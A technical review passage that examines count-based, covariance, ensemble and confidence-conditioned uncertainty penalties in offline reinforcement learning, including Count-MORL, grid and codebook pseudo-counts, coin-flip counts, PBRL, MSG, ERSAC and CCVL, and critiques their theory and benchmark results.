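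In theory, learning can exploit such a surface. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves an error bound for a method that evaluates a policy by repeatedly fitting neural networks. The bound depends on the dimension of the surface rather than on the number of coordinates. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves a similar result for choosing treatments based on recorded patient characteristics.

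*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) gives direct evidence for low-dimensional data. It proves that, under certain conditions, the states a program reaches concentrate near a surface of at most 2d_a + 1 dimensions, where d_a is the number of action dimensions. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 state coordinates, this limit is 13. The earlier *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023) gave a limit of d_a + 1, which would be 7 for HalfCheetah.

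Tiwari and colleagues then estimated the dimension of the states that trained policies visited in four simulated robot tasks. All four estimates were below 2d_a + 1 and far below the number of state coordinates. They also tested an artificial system with one control, where an unrestricted controller could reach every state. As they raised the number of state coordinates from 3 to 10, the estimated dimension stayed within the limit of 3.

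The theorem applies only to short stretches of time from a fixed state, and it assumes deterministic transitions and very wide networks with one hidden layer. More importantly for counting, it concerns states, not state-action pairs. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in a given state, the actions add no dimensions, but the data contain no alternatives to compare. If the policy varies all six torques independently, the pairs can fill up to 19 dimensions, 13 from the states and 6 from the actions. At the rate for cells, halving the error would take about 2 million times as much data in 19 dimensions, 33,000 times as much in 13 and 512 times as much in 7.

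Offline methods succeed on these robots, which is indirect evidence that the problem is easier than the worst case in 23 dimensions. Low-dimensional data, a smoother Q-function, or large differences in value between good and bad actions could each explain this. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* suggests that useful behaviour occupies only a small part of the space, but presents this as a hypothesis and notes that the robots it examined were similar to one another.

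Even if the robot's movements lie near a low-dimensional surface, each independent random input adds another dimension to the recorded data. Many approximate counting methods therefore use features or codes instead of the raw coordinates. Ideally, these features or codes leave out the random inputs.

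## Approximate counts from hash codes, grids and learned codebooks

An approximate count requires a rule for which state-action pairs are similar enough to count together. A program can give similar pairs the same label and count how often each label occurs, or it can fit a function whose output behaves like a count. Either result can replace n(s, a) in a penalty. Most of these rules come from research on online exploration.

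### Online origins

Bellemare and colleagues introduced the term pseudo-count in 2016. They started from a density model, which assigns a probability to every state. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If these were ordinary frequencies, the state would have appeared n̂ times among M observations:

ρ = n̂/M and ρ′ = (n̂ + 1)/(M + 1)

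Eliminating M gives the pseudo-count:

n̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more observation of a state raises its probability under the model from 0.01 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is about 5. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 99, because the model had little left to learn about that state.

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) lists three strict requirements that the formula places on the model: the probabilities must add up to 1, another observation of a state must always raise its probability, and the model must train exactly once on each visit. The last requirement fits poorly with offline training, which usually passes over the dataset many times. After long training, one more update barely changes ρ, so n̂ can be very large even for a state that appears only once in the dataset.

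In 2017, Tang and colleagues avoided density models by counting hash codes, which are short strings of bits computed from a state. In a common version, each bit records which side of a random plane the state lies on, so similar states tend to share a code. Two states 10 degrees apart agree on each bit with probability 17/18, so they share a 16-bit code about 40 per cent of the time and a 64-bit code about 3 per cent of the time. Longer codes therefore separate states more finely, as narrower cells do in a grid. Tang and colleagues also used codes that a neural network learns from the data, and later work applied this version to offline reinforcement learning.

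### Count-MORL: counting binary codes

Kim and Oh named their 2023 algorithm Count-MORL. They knew of one earlier offline method based on counts, *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which learns Q-values for many confidence levels at once and was tested on problems with discrete actions. Count-MORL instead learns a transition model and penalises the rewards in simulated experience:

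1. Train seven neural networks on the dataset. Each predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward. Keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Attach an autoencoder to a hidden layer of each network. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer, which here has d units with outputs between 0 and 1. Rounding these outputs turns every state-action pair into a code of d bits.
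3. Count the recorded pairs that have each code. Any pair then has five counts, one from each network, with mean n̄ and standard deviation σ.
4. Set the approximate count n̂ to n̄ − 0.5σ (the low variant), n̄ (average) or n̄ + 0.5σ (high).
5. Simulate the current policy for 5 or 20 steps from recorded states, drawing one of the five networks at random for each step. Replace every predicted reward r̂ with r̂ − β/√n̂, or with r̂ − β if n̂ is not positive.
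6. Train the policy with soft actor-critic on batches that are 5 per cent recorded and 95 per cent simulated transitions.

The rule in step 5 gives a pair with no records the same penalty as a pair with one, but a higher penalty when the average count falls between 0 and 1. For example, if one network gives a pair a count of 1 and the other four give it 0, the average count is 0.2 and the penalty is 2.2β, more than twice the penalty for a pair that no network has counted. The cap in the theoretical version of the penalty prevents this.

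The theory also allows for wrong counts. Kim and Oh write C for their finite-class bound on the error in a pair's transition probabilities, capped at 1, and Ĉ for the same bound with n̂ in place of the true count. They define ε as the largest difference between C and Ĉ over all pairs. With rewards between −R_max and R_max, they prove that the loss is at most

2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · (E[Ĉ(s, a)] + ε)

where (s, a) follows the optimal policy's occupancy in the learned model.

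In a continuous space, this ε is nearly always large. Almost every pair has a true count of zero, so C = 1. If such a pair shares a code with enough records to bring Ĉ down to 0.1, ε is at least 0.9. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the ε term alone is then at least 17,820, while no policy can lose more than 200. The definition counts all sharing between different pairs as error, even if the pairs behave identically, so the guarantee is informative only where exact counts would have worked.

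### What the small grids test

Kim and Oh first checked their counts on four 8×8 grids. With four moves per square, each grid has 256 state-action pairs, few enough to count exactly. One grid was empty and three contained lava, which the program had to avoid. The datasets held between 140,000 and a million transitions, collected from programs as they trained with Q-learning. With 20-bit codes, the approximate count equalled the true count for every pair on all four grids.

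This confirms that the autoencoder can keep different pairs apart, but random codes would probably have passed the test too, since 256 random 20-bit codes would all differ with a probability of about 97 per cent. Kim and Oh found that codes shorter than 20 bits merged some pairs, although eight bits are enough in principle to label all 256.

In a continuous problem, state-action pairs hardly ever repeat exactly, so a useful code has to merge pairs that behave alike, and there is no true count to check the result against. The grids required the opposite ability, since merging any two pairs there would have counted as a mistake.

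### Scores and tuning on D4RL

The main experiments used 12 D4RL datasets, from three simulated robots and four kinds of behaviour. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100. Count-MORL scored 78.8, averaged over five training runs per dataset. RAMBO, which alters its model adversarially to make value estimates conservative, came second with 68.9. MOPO, which penalises the uncertainty that its own networks predict, scored 37.6. Count-MORL's score was strong for 2023, though below the 83.6 of the best pessimistic method in Ni and colleagues' 2026 comparison on running tasks.

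The 41-point gap between Count-MORL and MOPO may overstate the benefit of counting, even though Count-MORL takes its basic design and most settings from MOPO. Kim and Oh took some baseline scores from other papers but ran MOPO, COMBO and conservative Q-learning themselves, because the original papers had used an older version of the datasets. They note that their reruns scored below the original results. On one walking dataset, their MOPO scored −0.1, slightly worse than random.

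To make up for this, they also ran Count-MORL on the older datasets and compared it with the published scores. It averaged 69.7, against 66.8 for COMBO and 36.7 for MOPO. Its lead over COMBO was only 3 points, compared with 23 using the rerun scores, but its lead over MOPO remained large.

Tuning may explain part of the rest. For each dataset, Kim and Oh chose β from four values, the length of the simulated runs from two, the code length from five and the count variant from three, which allows 120 combinations. The headline figure uses the best count variant and code length for each dataset. Their detailed results make it possible to compute the average with one of these choices held fixed:

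| Choice held fixed on all 12 datasets | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (headline result) | 78.8 |
| Low count | 76.5 |
| Average count | 77.5 |
| High count | 78.0 |
| 16-bit codes | 72.8 |
| 32-bit codes | 74.3 |
| 50-bit codes | 77.0 |
| 64-bit codes | 74.9 |
| 80-bit codes | 73.2 |

Every row is above RAMBO's 68.9, so neither choice alone accounts for the lead. Part of the gain from choosing is also luck. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3, and picking the best of five equally good code lengths would add about 1.6 points on average. The same selection effect makes an offline program overestimate the value of actions.

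The penalty coefficient β is harder to judge, because Kim and Oh don't report scores with β fixed across datasets. They also sometimes changed β between count variants. On the medium-quality HalfCheetah data, for example, they used β = 1 for the low and average counts but β = 3 for the high count, so a difference in scores may come from β. The differences are often small anyway, as on the HalfCheetah replay data, where the three variants scored 71.2, 71.1 and 71.5.

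Kim and Oh suggest choosing the variant by the quality of the data. The low count worked best on random behaviour and the high count on a mixture of medium and expert behaviour. They argue that the penalty for unseen pairs stays at β, so lowering the counts of other pairs makes recorded behaviour less attractive by comparison, which helps if that behaviour is bad. On this account, the variants adjust how closely the policy follows the data rather than setting confidence limits on the count.

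The counts were low. In the best runs, they averaged 5 to 10 records per code in use, or 100,000 to 200,000 codes for a dataset of a million transitions. At a count of 5 to 10, the penalty is between 0.32β and 0.45β, so the penalty for unseen pairs is only two to three times as large. The theoretical bound could not be used to separate the two cases, because even with only 1,000 candidate models it is uninformative below 20 records.

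The number of records per code can vary widely, and a typical record lies in a code that holds more records than average. Some codes may therefore hold hundreds of records, in which case the square-root rule would matter more. But as with grid cells, many of those records may be successive frames of one stride.

The experiments don't show whether the improvement comes from the count or the tuning. Kim and Oh plot learning curves against MOPO and attribute the improvement to counting alone, but Count-MORL simulated 20 steps at a time on half of the datasets, whereas MOPO typically uses much shorter runs. To separate the two effects, one could keep the networks, the simulated runs and the tuning budget the same and apply a fixed penalty to every unseen code, regardless of the counts elsewhere.

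### Grid cells and codebooks

Two later methods apply the penalty directly to the Q-function and need no transition model. Shen and Huang divide the recorded range of each state and action dimension into equal parts, combine the part numbers into a single integer and count how often each integer occurs. Their algorithm, GPC-SAC, adds these grid-mapping pseudo-counts to soft actor-critic.

The grid has to be coarse when there are many dimensions. Shen and Huang used 30 parts per dimension in mazes with two-dimensional actions, and mostly five or six for HalfCheetah and the walking robot. They list only one part per dimension for a simulated hand whose actions have 24 to 28 dimensions. All actions within the recorded range then fall into the same cell, so familiar and unfamiliar actions in the same state get the same count.

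Shen and Huang prove that a multiple of their penalty bounds the error in each update when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They make the cells as small as necessary and take the multiple from an unspecified point inside each cell, so the proof doesn't determine how large the penalty should be on a grid with five parts per dimension.

*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, replaces the fixed grid with learned codebooks. A codebook is a list of reference vectors, and the label of a pair depends on which vectors are closest to it:

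1. An encoder network turns the state and action into 64 numbers and splits them into four groups of 16.
2. Each group has its own codebook of 256 vectors. The program finds the nearest vector and records its position in the list.
3. The four positions form the pair's label. There are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible labels, as many as a 32-bit code allows.
4. A decoder network receives the four chosen vectors together with the original state and tries to reconstruct the action. Its errors train the encoder.

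Standard training moves only the vectors that the encoder chooses, so some vectors are never used. To fix this, the researchers borrowed a method from fuzzy clustering that moves every vector a little towards every data point. The nearest vectors move most, and rarely used ones get larger steps. In a test with eight codebooks and 100,000 data points, the method raised the share of vectors in use from about 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

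Training on HalfCheetah expert data failed without the fuzzy updates. It also failed with one or two codebooks, while four and eight gave similar results. Two codebooks allow 65,536 labels, so a million transitions would average at least 15 per label. That is not much more than the 5 to 10 records per code in Count-MORL's best runs, which suggests that the average count alone doesn't determine whether a code is fine enough.

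Step 4 may have a side effect. The decoder already receives the state, so the label only has to describe the action. The reconstruction error doesn't penalize the encoder for giving an action the same label in two very different states. A treatment that is common for one illness could then have a high count for another illness, even if nobody has tried it for that illness.

The program stores the counts in a counting Bloom filter, a compact table in which several hash functions assign counters to each label. Each occurrence of a label adds 1 to all of its counters, and the smallest counter gives the label's count. Two labels may share a counter, so the filter can overestimate a count but never underestimate it. An overestimate makes the penalty too small, which is more dangerous than making it too large. In tests on grids of 8×8 and 16×16 squares, the filter reproduced the true counts of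 10,000 random moves. The squares were already discrete, so these tests did not check the encoder.

### A count that rises without new data

For a pair with approximate count n, the two methods use these penalties:

- *Grid:* α√(ln T/n), where T is the number of the current training epoch
- *Codebook:* β ln(t)/√n, where t is the number of the current training step

Both shrink as one over the square root of the count, so rare pairs get larger penalties. One sentence in the 2026 paper wrongly states that a low count means a small penalty. The formula beside it and the later description of the method both contradict this.

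The time factors are also puzzling. The codebook paper's penalties are meant to be large early in training and smaller later, but ln(t) grows. It doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, which doubles the penalty at a fixed count. The count would have to quadruple to keep the penalty the same.

Shen and Huang derive their factor from Hoeffding's inequality. They set the permitted failure probability to 1/T² because, they reason, estimates should become more reliable as training goes on. However, a smaller failure probability requires a wider interval, and extra epochs add no records that could narrow it.

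In both methods, the penalties fall during training because the counts rise. Shen and Huang define n as the number of times a pair has been selected, and the codebook paper also describes counts that increase during training. This makes sense online, where each selection produces a new outcome. But an offline program may select an untried treatment 10,000 times during training without learning anything about its effect. If each selection adds to the count, the penalty factor 1/√n still falls to a hundredth of its initial value.

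These selections probably matter a lot in GPC-SAC. Dividing each of HalfCheetah's 23 dimensions into five parts gives about 10¹⁶ cells, so counts from the dataset alone would seldom exceed 1. The penalty then acts partly as a schedule that starts cautiously and gradually lets the policy depart from the data. This may work well, but it doesn't measure sampling error.

The way the penalty enters the Q-function weakens the link further. Value iteration with lower confidence bounds subtracts the penalty from a target computed from the data, so the estimate settles at a definite value. Both of these methods instead subtract the penalty from the network's current estimate for an action the policy proposes, then train the network towards the result. Each update starts from the already lowered estimate, so the estimate keeps falling until it reaches a floor at zero or until fitting the recorded pairs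 raises it again. The count therefore controls how much each update subtracts, but the final reduction depends on the balance between the repeated penalty and the fit to recorded pairs.

### Results and computing cost

Both papers report D4RL scores for 15 running datasets, three mazes and three tasks with the simulated hand. The last column gives the highest score among the other methods in their comparisons.

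| Task | Grid counts | Codebook counts | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, average of 15 datasets | 78.5 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Small maze | 141.0 | 136.9 | 86.7 |
| Medium maze | 103.7 | 179.2 | 71.1 |
| Large maze | 134.3 | 231.7 | 64.5 |
| Hand, twirling a pen | 118.8 | 119.9 | 137.7 |
| Hand, using a hammer | 95.6 | 85.7 | 127.5 |
| Hand, opening a door | 101.0 | 103.0 | 105.2 |

Both counting methods win by a wide margin on the mazes, which have the fewest dimensions. On each of the three hand tasks, which have the most, at least one method without counts beats both of them. This pattern would be expected if approximate counts become less informative as dimensions are added. The codebook method beats the grid on two of the hand tasks but has a lower average across all three (102.9 against 105.1), although its paper states that it outperforms the grid on these tasks.

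On the running tasks, the codebook method scores one point higher than the best alternative, SAC-RND, but its scores vary by more than four points on average between training runs. SAC-RND bases its penalty on how badly one network predicts the output of a second, randomly initialised network.

One of the grid method's best results may not involve counting. On HalfCheetah with random behaviour, the method scored 31.0, above all five methods Shen and Huang compared it with, but they list a penalty coefficient α of 0 for this dataset, which removes the penalty. They chose α separately for each dataset, up to 70 for the hammer task, and recommend a value close to the dataset's mean.

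Grid counts added little training time in Shen and Huang's measurements. An epoch took 47.7 seconds with grid counts and 42.1 seconds with plain soft actor-critic, an increase of 13 per cent. PBRL, which trains ten Q-networks and uses their disagreement as the penalty, took 178.9 seconds. Memory use was 1.3 gigabytes with and without the grid.

The codebook method needed only 0.2 gigabytes. It too builds on soft actor-critic, and it adds an encoder and decoder, so most of this reduction probably comes from other differences between the programs. It took 0.56 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.46 for the grid method. But the researchers describe this as the time in deployment, when a policy no longer needs counts, so it is little evidence of how long counting takes.

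*Discrete Uncertainty Quantification for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pérez, Corrochano and colleagues, 2023) proposes another discrete measure. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions it as an alternative based on unsupervised representations but prefers ensembles of networks, citing evidence that ensembles give more accurate and better calibrated uncertainty estimates. The two studies it cites for this date from 2021 and 2022, so neither can have tested the 2023 method.

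### Coin flips as counters

Lobel and colleagues estimate counts without codes or cells. Each time a state occurs in the data, their method labels it with d fair coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1. A neural network then learns to predict the labels from the state by minimising squared error.

The labels are random, so the network cannot predict them. If a state occurs n times, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of its n labels. Call this average z for one of the coins. Its expectation is zero, and since each label has variance 1, the variance of the average is 1/n. Therefore

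E[z²] = 1/n

For a state that occurs three times, the three labels agree a quarter of the time, which makes z² equal to 1. Otherwise z is 1/3 or −1/3, and z² is 1/9. The expected value of z² is therefore 1/4 + (3/4)(1/9) = 1/3, which is 1/n for n = 3. The program averages z² over the d coins to estimate 1/n, then takes the square root to get 1/√n, the quantity that bonuses and penalties use.

Any labels with mean 0 and variance 1 would give the same estimate of 1/n on average, but Lobel and colleagues prove that coin flips give the least noisy estimate. With d coins, its relative standard deviation is √(2(1 − 1/n)/d), so the estimate is exact at n = 1. At high counts, it is typically off by about 32 per cent with 20 coins and about 10 per cent with 200.

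Unlike density models, the network can have any design and can train on the same data repeatedly. In two simple tasks with only images as input, Lobel and colleagues recovered the true counts, while the earlier pseudo-count methods they tested did not. Their bonus also beat existing exploration methods on most of nine difficult tasks.

States that are very different from all the training data need special treatment, because the network's output for them tends to be close to zero. An output of zero means 1/n = 0, as if the state had occurred infinitely often. The program would then get no bonus for exploring the state online, and offline it would get no penalty for unfamiliar state-action pairs, where the penalty matters most.

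Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, scaled so that its mean square is 1. Where the trained part outputs zero, the estimated count is about 1. For familiar states, training cancels the random part. The correction relies on the trained part staying near zero for unfamiliar inputs, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

Later work has also mostly used coin-flip counts for exploration. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies them to pairs of a prompt and a response. *Count Counts* (2025) and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) apply them to reasoning in language models. An offline version would be simple to build, since it would only need to train the network once on all recorded state-action pairs and subtract β times the estimate of 1/√n.

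In a continuous space, however, the counts from such a version would depend on the network's size and how long it trains. Nearly every recorded pair is unique, so a network with enough capacity and training time could memorise all the labels. Its squared output would then be 1 at every recorded pair, giving a count of 1 each time. Higher counts arise only because the network does not fit neighbouring pairs separately.

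### Pairs that share a count

All these methods need a way to determine which state-action pairs count as the same, and none learns it from how much the true outcomes differ. The grid uses distance in the raw coordinates, while the codebook preserves what helps reconstruct the action. Count-MORL comes closest to using outcomes, because its autoencoder compresses features that a network learned for predicting the next state and reward. But the network learned those features from the recorded pairs, so they may omit information that matters only for untried actions.

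Suppose 10,000 patients received an antibiotic and none was allergic to it. Each patient's state consists of 100 measurements, one of which is the allergy. An encoder trained to reconstruct all 100 loses little accuracy by leaving one out. If it leaves out the allergy, giving the antibiotic to an allergic patient gets a count of 10,000, and the penalty is β/100 instead of β. A longer code might preserve the allergy, but it would also preserve random variation in the other 99 measurements and split the 10,000 records into many small groups.

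The D4RL experiments measured how well the final policies performed, not whether low counts coincided with large errors. Reconstruction error did rise when the codebook was tested on unfamiliar data, made by adding noise to recorded pairs. But the penalty uses the count, and a noisy pair with a large reconstruction error can still receive a common label and therefore a high count.

A more direct test would remove all records of one treatment for one group of patients, retrain the encoder and the model, and compare the counts with the prediction errors on the removed records. If the errors are large where the counts are high, the code merges pairs that should be separate. This test can't be run for the antibiotic in allergic patients, because there are no such records to remove.

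## Counts compared with covariance, ensemble and Bayesian measures

With codes and grid cells, each record counts either fully toward a state-action pair or not at all. A covariance measure allows partial relevance. It describes each pair by a feature vector φ(s, a), a list of d numbers such as doses and test results. A pair that never occurs in the data can then have low uncertainty if other records determine the effect of its features.

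### The covariance measure

Let φᵢ be the feature vector of the i-th record. The measure is

u(s, a) = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI

The outer product φᵢφᵢᵀ is the d × d matrix of pairwise products of the entries of φᵢ. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The small positive constant λ keeps Λ invertible even if some features never appear in the data. Multiplying u by a constant β gives a penalty.

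Exact counts are a special case. Give every pair its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Each record then adds 1 to a single entry on the diagonal of Λ, so the entry for a pair with n records is n + λ, and

u(s, a) = 1/√(n(s, a) + λ)

With other features, solving this formula for n gives an equivalent count, 1/u² − λ.

In the earlier example of a drug whose effect is a straight line in its dose, 50 patients received 10 mg and 50 received 30 mg, with one decision per patient. If the two features are the constant 1 and z = (dose − 20)/10, the recorded feature vectors are (1, −1) and (1, 1). With λ = 1, Λ is then 101 times the identity matrix, so u² = (1 + z²)/101.

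| Dose | Records | u | Equivalent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 50 | 0.14 | 49.5 |
| 20 mg | 0 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 40 mg | 0 | 0.22 | 19 |
| 120 mg | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

No patient received 20 mg, but a straight-line model estimates its effect more precisely than the effect of either recorded dose. The estimate at 20 mg is the average of the estimates at 10 and 30 mg, so it uses all 100 records.

The low u at 20 mg depends entirely on the assumption of a straight line. If the true effect is curved, more records reduce u but not the error from fitting a line. Recorded outcomes are not used to compute Λ, so outcomes that contradict the line leave u unchanged.

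Problems with several decisions need a stronger assumption. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the linear Markov decision process, in which the expected reward and every transition probability are linear in φ, so the Q-function of every policy is too. βu then bounds the error of each update with high probability if β is large enough. In the paper's version, β grows with √d. For a table with 1,000 states and ten actions, √d is 100, so this bound is far looser than one derived directly for tables, where the number of state-action pairs enters only through a logarithm.

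Jin and colleagues prove that pessimistic value iteration with a penalty of this form is the best possible in linear problems, up to factors of the dimension and the number of steps. Their upper bound requires no minimum coverage. It holds even if the experimenter chose each action in response to earlier results, provided that the outcomes follow the environment's true probabilities.

### Ensembles and the posterior

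The covariance measure also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose Q is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Bai and colleagues show that if each training target equals the true value plus normal noise of variance 1, the posterior variance of Q(s, a) is exactly φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. In the tabular case, the inverse of this variance starts at λ and grows by 1 with each record of the state-action pair, so after n records the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(n + λ).

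Bai and colleagues describe this uncertainty as roughly proportional to the "reciprocal-count", but their formula divides by the square root of the count. Only the variance shrinks in proportion to the reciprocal of the count.

Computing a posterior for a large neural network is impractical, so researchers often use an ensemble instead. They train several networks from different random starting weights and use the standard deviation of the networks' predictions as the measure of uncertainty. Bai and colleagues do this with Q-networks in their algorithm, PBRL. They take the claim that such an ensemble approximates the posterior from earlier work on exploration and do not prove it.

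A table with one decision per patient shows what the claim requires. Suppose each member of the ensemble starts from a random value w₀ with variance 1/λ. It then fits the same n outcomes yᵢ by minimising Σᵢ(w − yᵢ)² + λ(w − w₀)², where the last term pulls it back towards its own start. The solution is

w = (Σᵢ yᵢ + λw₀)/(n + λ)

Only w₀ differs between members, so their standard deviation is √λ/(n + λ), which shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n. With λ = 1 and 99 records it is 0.01, a tenth of the posterior standard deviation. The members match the posterior if separate random noise of variance 1 is also added to every outcome before each member is fitted. Giving each member a different random resample of the records has a similar effect once the pair has more than a few records.

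PBRL's training formula uses the same dataset for every network and adds no such noise. The networks' disagreement may therefore shrink faster than 1/√n, which would make the penalty too small where records are moderately plentiful.

Bai and colleagues found that penalising only the targets computed from recorded transitions did not control the values of unrecorded actions. PBRL therefore also samples actions from its current policy and trains each network towards its own estimate minus a penalty. When values are stored in a table, each of these artificial samples adds 1 to the count in the formula, although it contains no new evidence. The supporting theorem requires the samples to have correct targets, which are unknown for actions missing from the data.

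PBRL still outscored the other methods compared. It averaged 74.4 on 15 D4RL running datasets, or 76.7 with a fixed random network added to each ensemble member, while the next best method averaged 67.6. Bai and colleagues also measured how much the ensemble members disagreed about actions for a walking robot. Disagreement was lowest for recorded actions, slightly higher for slightly altered ones, and much higher for heavily altered or random ones. Disagreement therefore indicated which actions were unfamiliar, but the test did not compare it with the size of the errors.

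### How a shared target can reverse a penalty

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) identify another problem with ensembles of Q-networks in *Why So Pessimistic?*. Many algorithms train every network towards the same target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state-action pair, calculated as the networks' mean minus their standard deviation. This can raise some of the estimates, although it is meant to make them cautious.

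Penalizing the target at one state-action pair can raise the prediction at another. For example, a straight line through the average outcomes y₁₀ at 10 mg and y₃₀ at 30 mg predicts 1.5y₁₀ − 0.5y₃₀ at 0 mg. If the program lowers the target at 30 mg by 1, the prediction at 0 mg rises by 0.5. The same can happen with neural networks, because they can also give some targets negative weight.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove this for very wide networks. With shared targets, the program computes a standard deviation at each next pair and then combines them using weights that may be negative. For example, standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 with weights 1 and −0.5 give a total penalty of −0.4, which is a bonus. With independent targets, each network uses only its own values, and the program takes the standard deviation at the end, so the result can never be negative. In the example, it is between 0.4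 and 0.6, depending on how the two values vary together.

They then generated 1,000 small random datasets, using linear models, and found a bonus at one or more pairs in 221 of them. Each dataset had only 25 transitions, while states and actions together had 60 dimensions, so this result is weak evidence of how often bonuses occur with larger datasets. PBRL could have the same problem in a milder form. Each of its networks uses its own next value, but the program subtracts the same measure of disagreement from all their targets.

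Ghasemipour and colleagues' algorithm, MSG, trains each network on its own targets. They tested it on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. In the two versions of the largest maze, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 networks, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. The best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5. Training the networks on shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks, although switching between the two designs takes only two lines of code. On the running tasks, using 64 networks instead of four made no noticeable difference.

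The additional networks slow training. Four separate networks trained at 64 per cent of the speed of one, and 64 networks at 11 per cent. One shared network with 64 outputs kept 88 per cent of the single network's speed, but it was unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings.

When a dataset contains only expert behaviour, even independent networks can agree on the values of bad actions without having seen any, because nothing forces their estimates to differ. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore add a term that lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones. They found that this term can be necessary for narrow datasets and for robots whose movements are hard to predict.

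### Uncertainty about several actions at once

Many ensemble methods take the lowest prediction for each action separately. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) point out that this ignores how the errors in different actions' estimates are related. Suppose a policy chooses between two treatments with equal probability, and the networks' estimates for each have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the policy's average value has a standard deviation of 0.71. If one treatment's estimate is too high whenever the other's is too low by the same amount, the errors cancel and the standard deviation is 0.

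Their algorithm, ERSAC, therefore considers the Q-values of all actions in a state together. In one version, the plausible combinations form an ellipsoid around the mean estimate μ, and the policy's worst-case value is

πᵀμ − Υ√(πᵀΣπ)

π is the vector of action probabilities, Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimates in that state, and Υ sets the size of the ellipsoid. Taking the minimum for each action separately corresponds to a box around the estimates, which includes the case where every action has its worst value at once, even if no network predicts it.

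The difference between the ellipsoid and the box mattered most with little data. In RiverSwim, a small problem with exact states, an ellipsoid covering 90 per cent of the estimates scored 60 and the box scored 47 when datasets had ten transitions per state. With 1,000 transitions per state, they scored 100 and 99. In a simulated lunar landing with 1,000 transitions, the ellipsoid scored 97 and the box 69.

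ERSAC can also replace the ensemble with an Epinet, a single network that takes a random vector as an additional input. Different random vectors produce different Q-values, and the spread of these values represents the uncertainty. A fixed random component keeps these Q-values different where data are scarce. Training adds random noise to the targets. The ensemble in the table example also needed such noise to match the posterior.

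Chenreddy and Delage warn that, without further restrictions, ERSAC's training objective allows all the estimates to collapse to a single value. They suggest remedies such as stopping training early, but early stopping makes the measured uncertainty depend partly on when training stops. ERSAC also uses one cautious target for all its estimates, the design that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticise.

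Chenreddy and Delage show that the ellipsoid can do better than the box, but they did not compare either with a count-based penalty such as β/√n. RiverSwim is small enough that they could have counted every state-action pair exactly.

### Values for many confidence levels

Users usually choose the size of all these penalties before training. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Joey Hong, Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine, postpones this choice. Its algorithm, CCVL, learns a function Q(s, a, δ) for all δ between 0 and 1. Each value should be the highest number that lies below the true optimal value with probability at least 1 − δ.

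In a table, one training update works as follows:

1. Draw a confidence parameter δ at random.
2. Draw several pairs of smaller parameters, δ₁ and δ₂.
3. For each pair, compute the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, δ₂) − α√(log(1/δ₁)/max{n(s, a), 1}), where α is a tuning constant.
4. Move Q(s, a, δ) towards the highest target.

In the exact version, searching over smaller parameters doesn't change the target. A larger δ₁ gives a smaller penalty, and the three researchers prove that the learned values never fall as δ₂ rises, so the target is always highest at δ₁ = δ₂ = δ. CCVL therefore learns the values that ordinary count-based penalties of many sizes would produce. For example, the penalty at δ = 0.05 is about twice the penalty at δ = 0.5.

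These levels are not calibrated probabilities, because the theorem guarantees a lower bound only for some suitable α, and in practice α is tuned. A value estimate labelled δ = 0.05 may therefore exceed the true value more or less often than 5 per cent of the time.

When the policy runs, the program chooses δ using what it has observed so far. It is supposed to favour levels whose Q-values are consistent with the observed rewards and next states. The printed formula does the opposite because it makes each level's probability proportional to its squared error, which is presumably a mistake.

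For problems too large for a table, the researchers tried to estimate 1/n(s, a) from the last hidden layer of the Q-network. They used the square of the covariance measure, with λ = 0 and a separate matrix for each action. This estimate did not distinguish recorded actions well enough from other actions in the same state. Estimating 1/n(s) for states alone worked better.

The practical version of CCVL therefore uses state counts. It adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones, with a weight proportional to 1/√n(s). This weight is small in states that appear often in the dataset, even for actions never recorded there, so CCVL relies on the comparison with recorded actions to keep those actions' values down.

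The main test used 17 Atari games. Two of the three datasets were random samples from a large collection of recorded play. A score of 100 equals the performance of an early deep Q-network.

| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | CCVL, fixed δ | CCVL, adaptive δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
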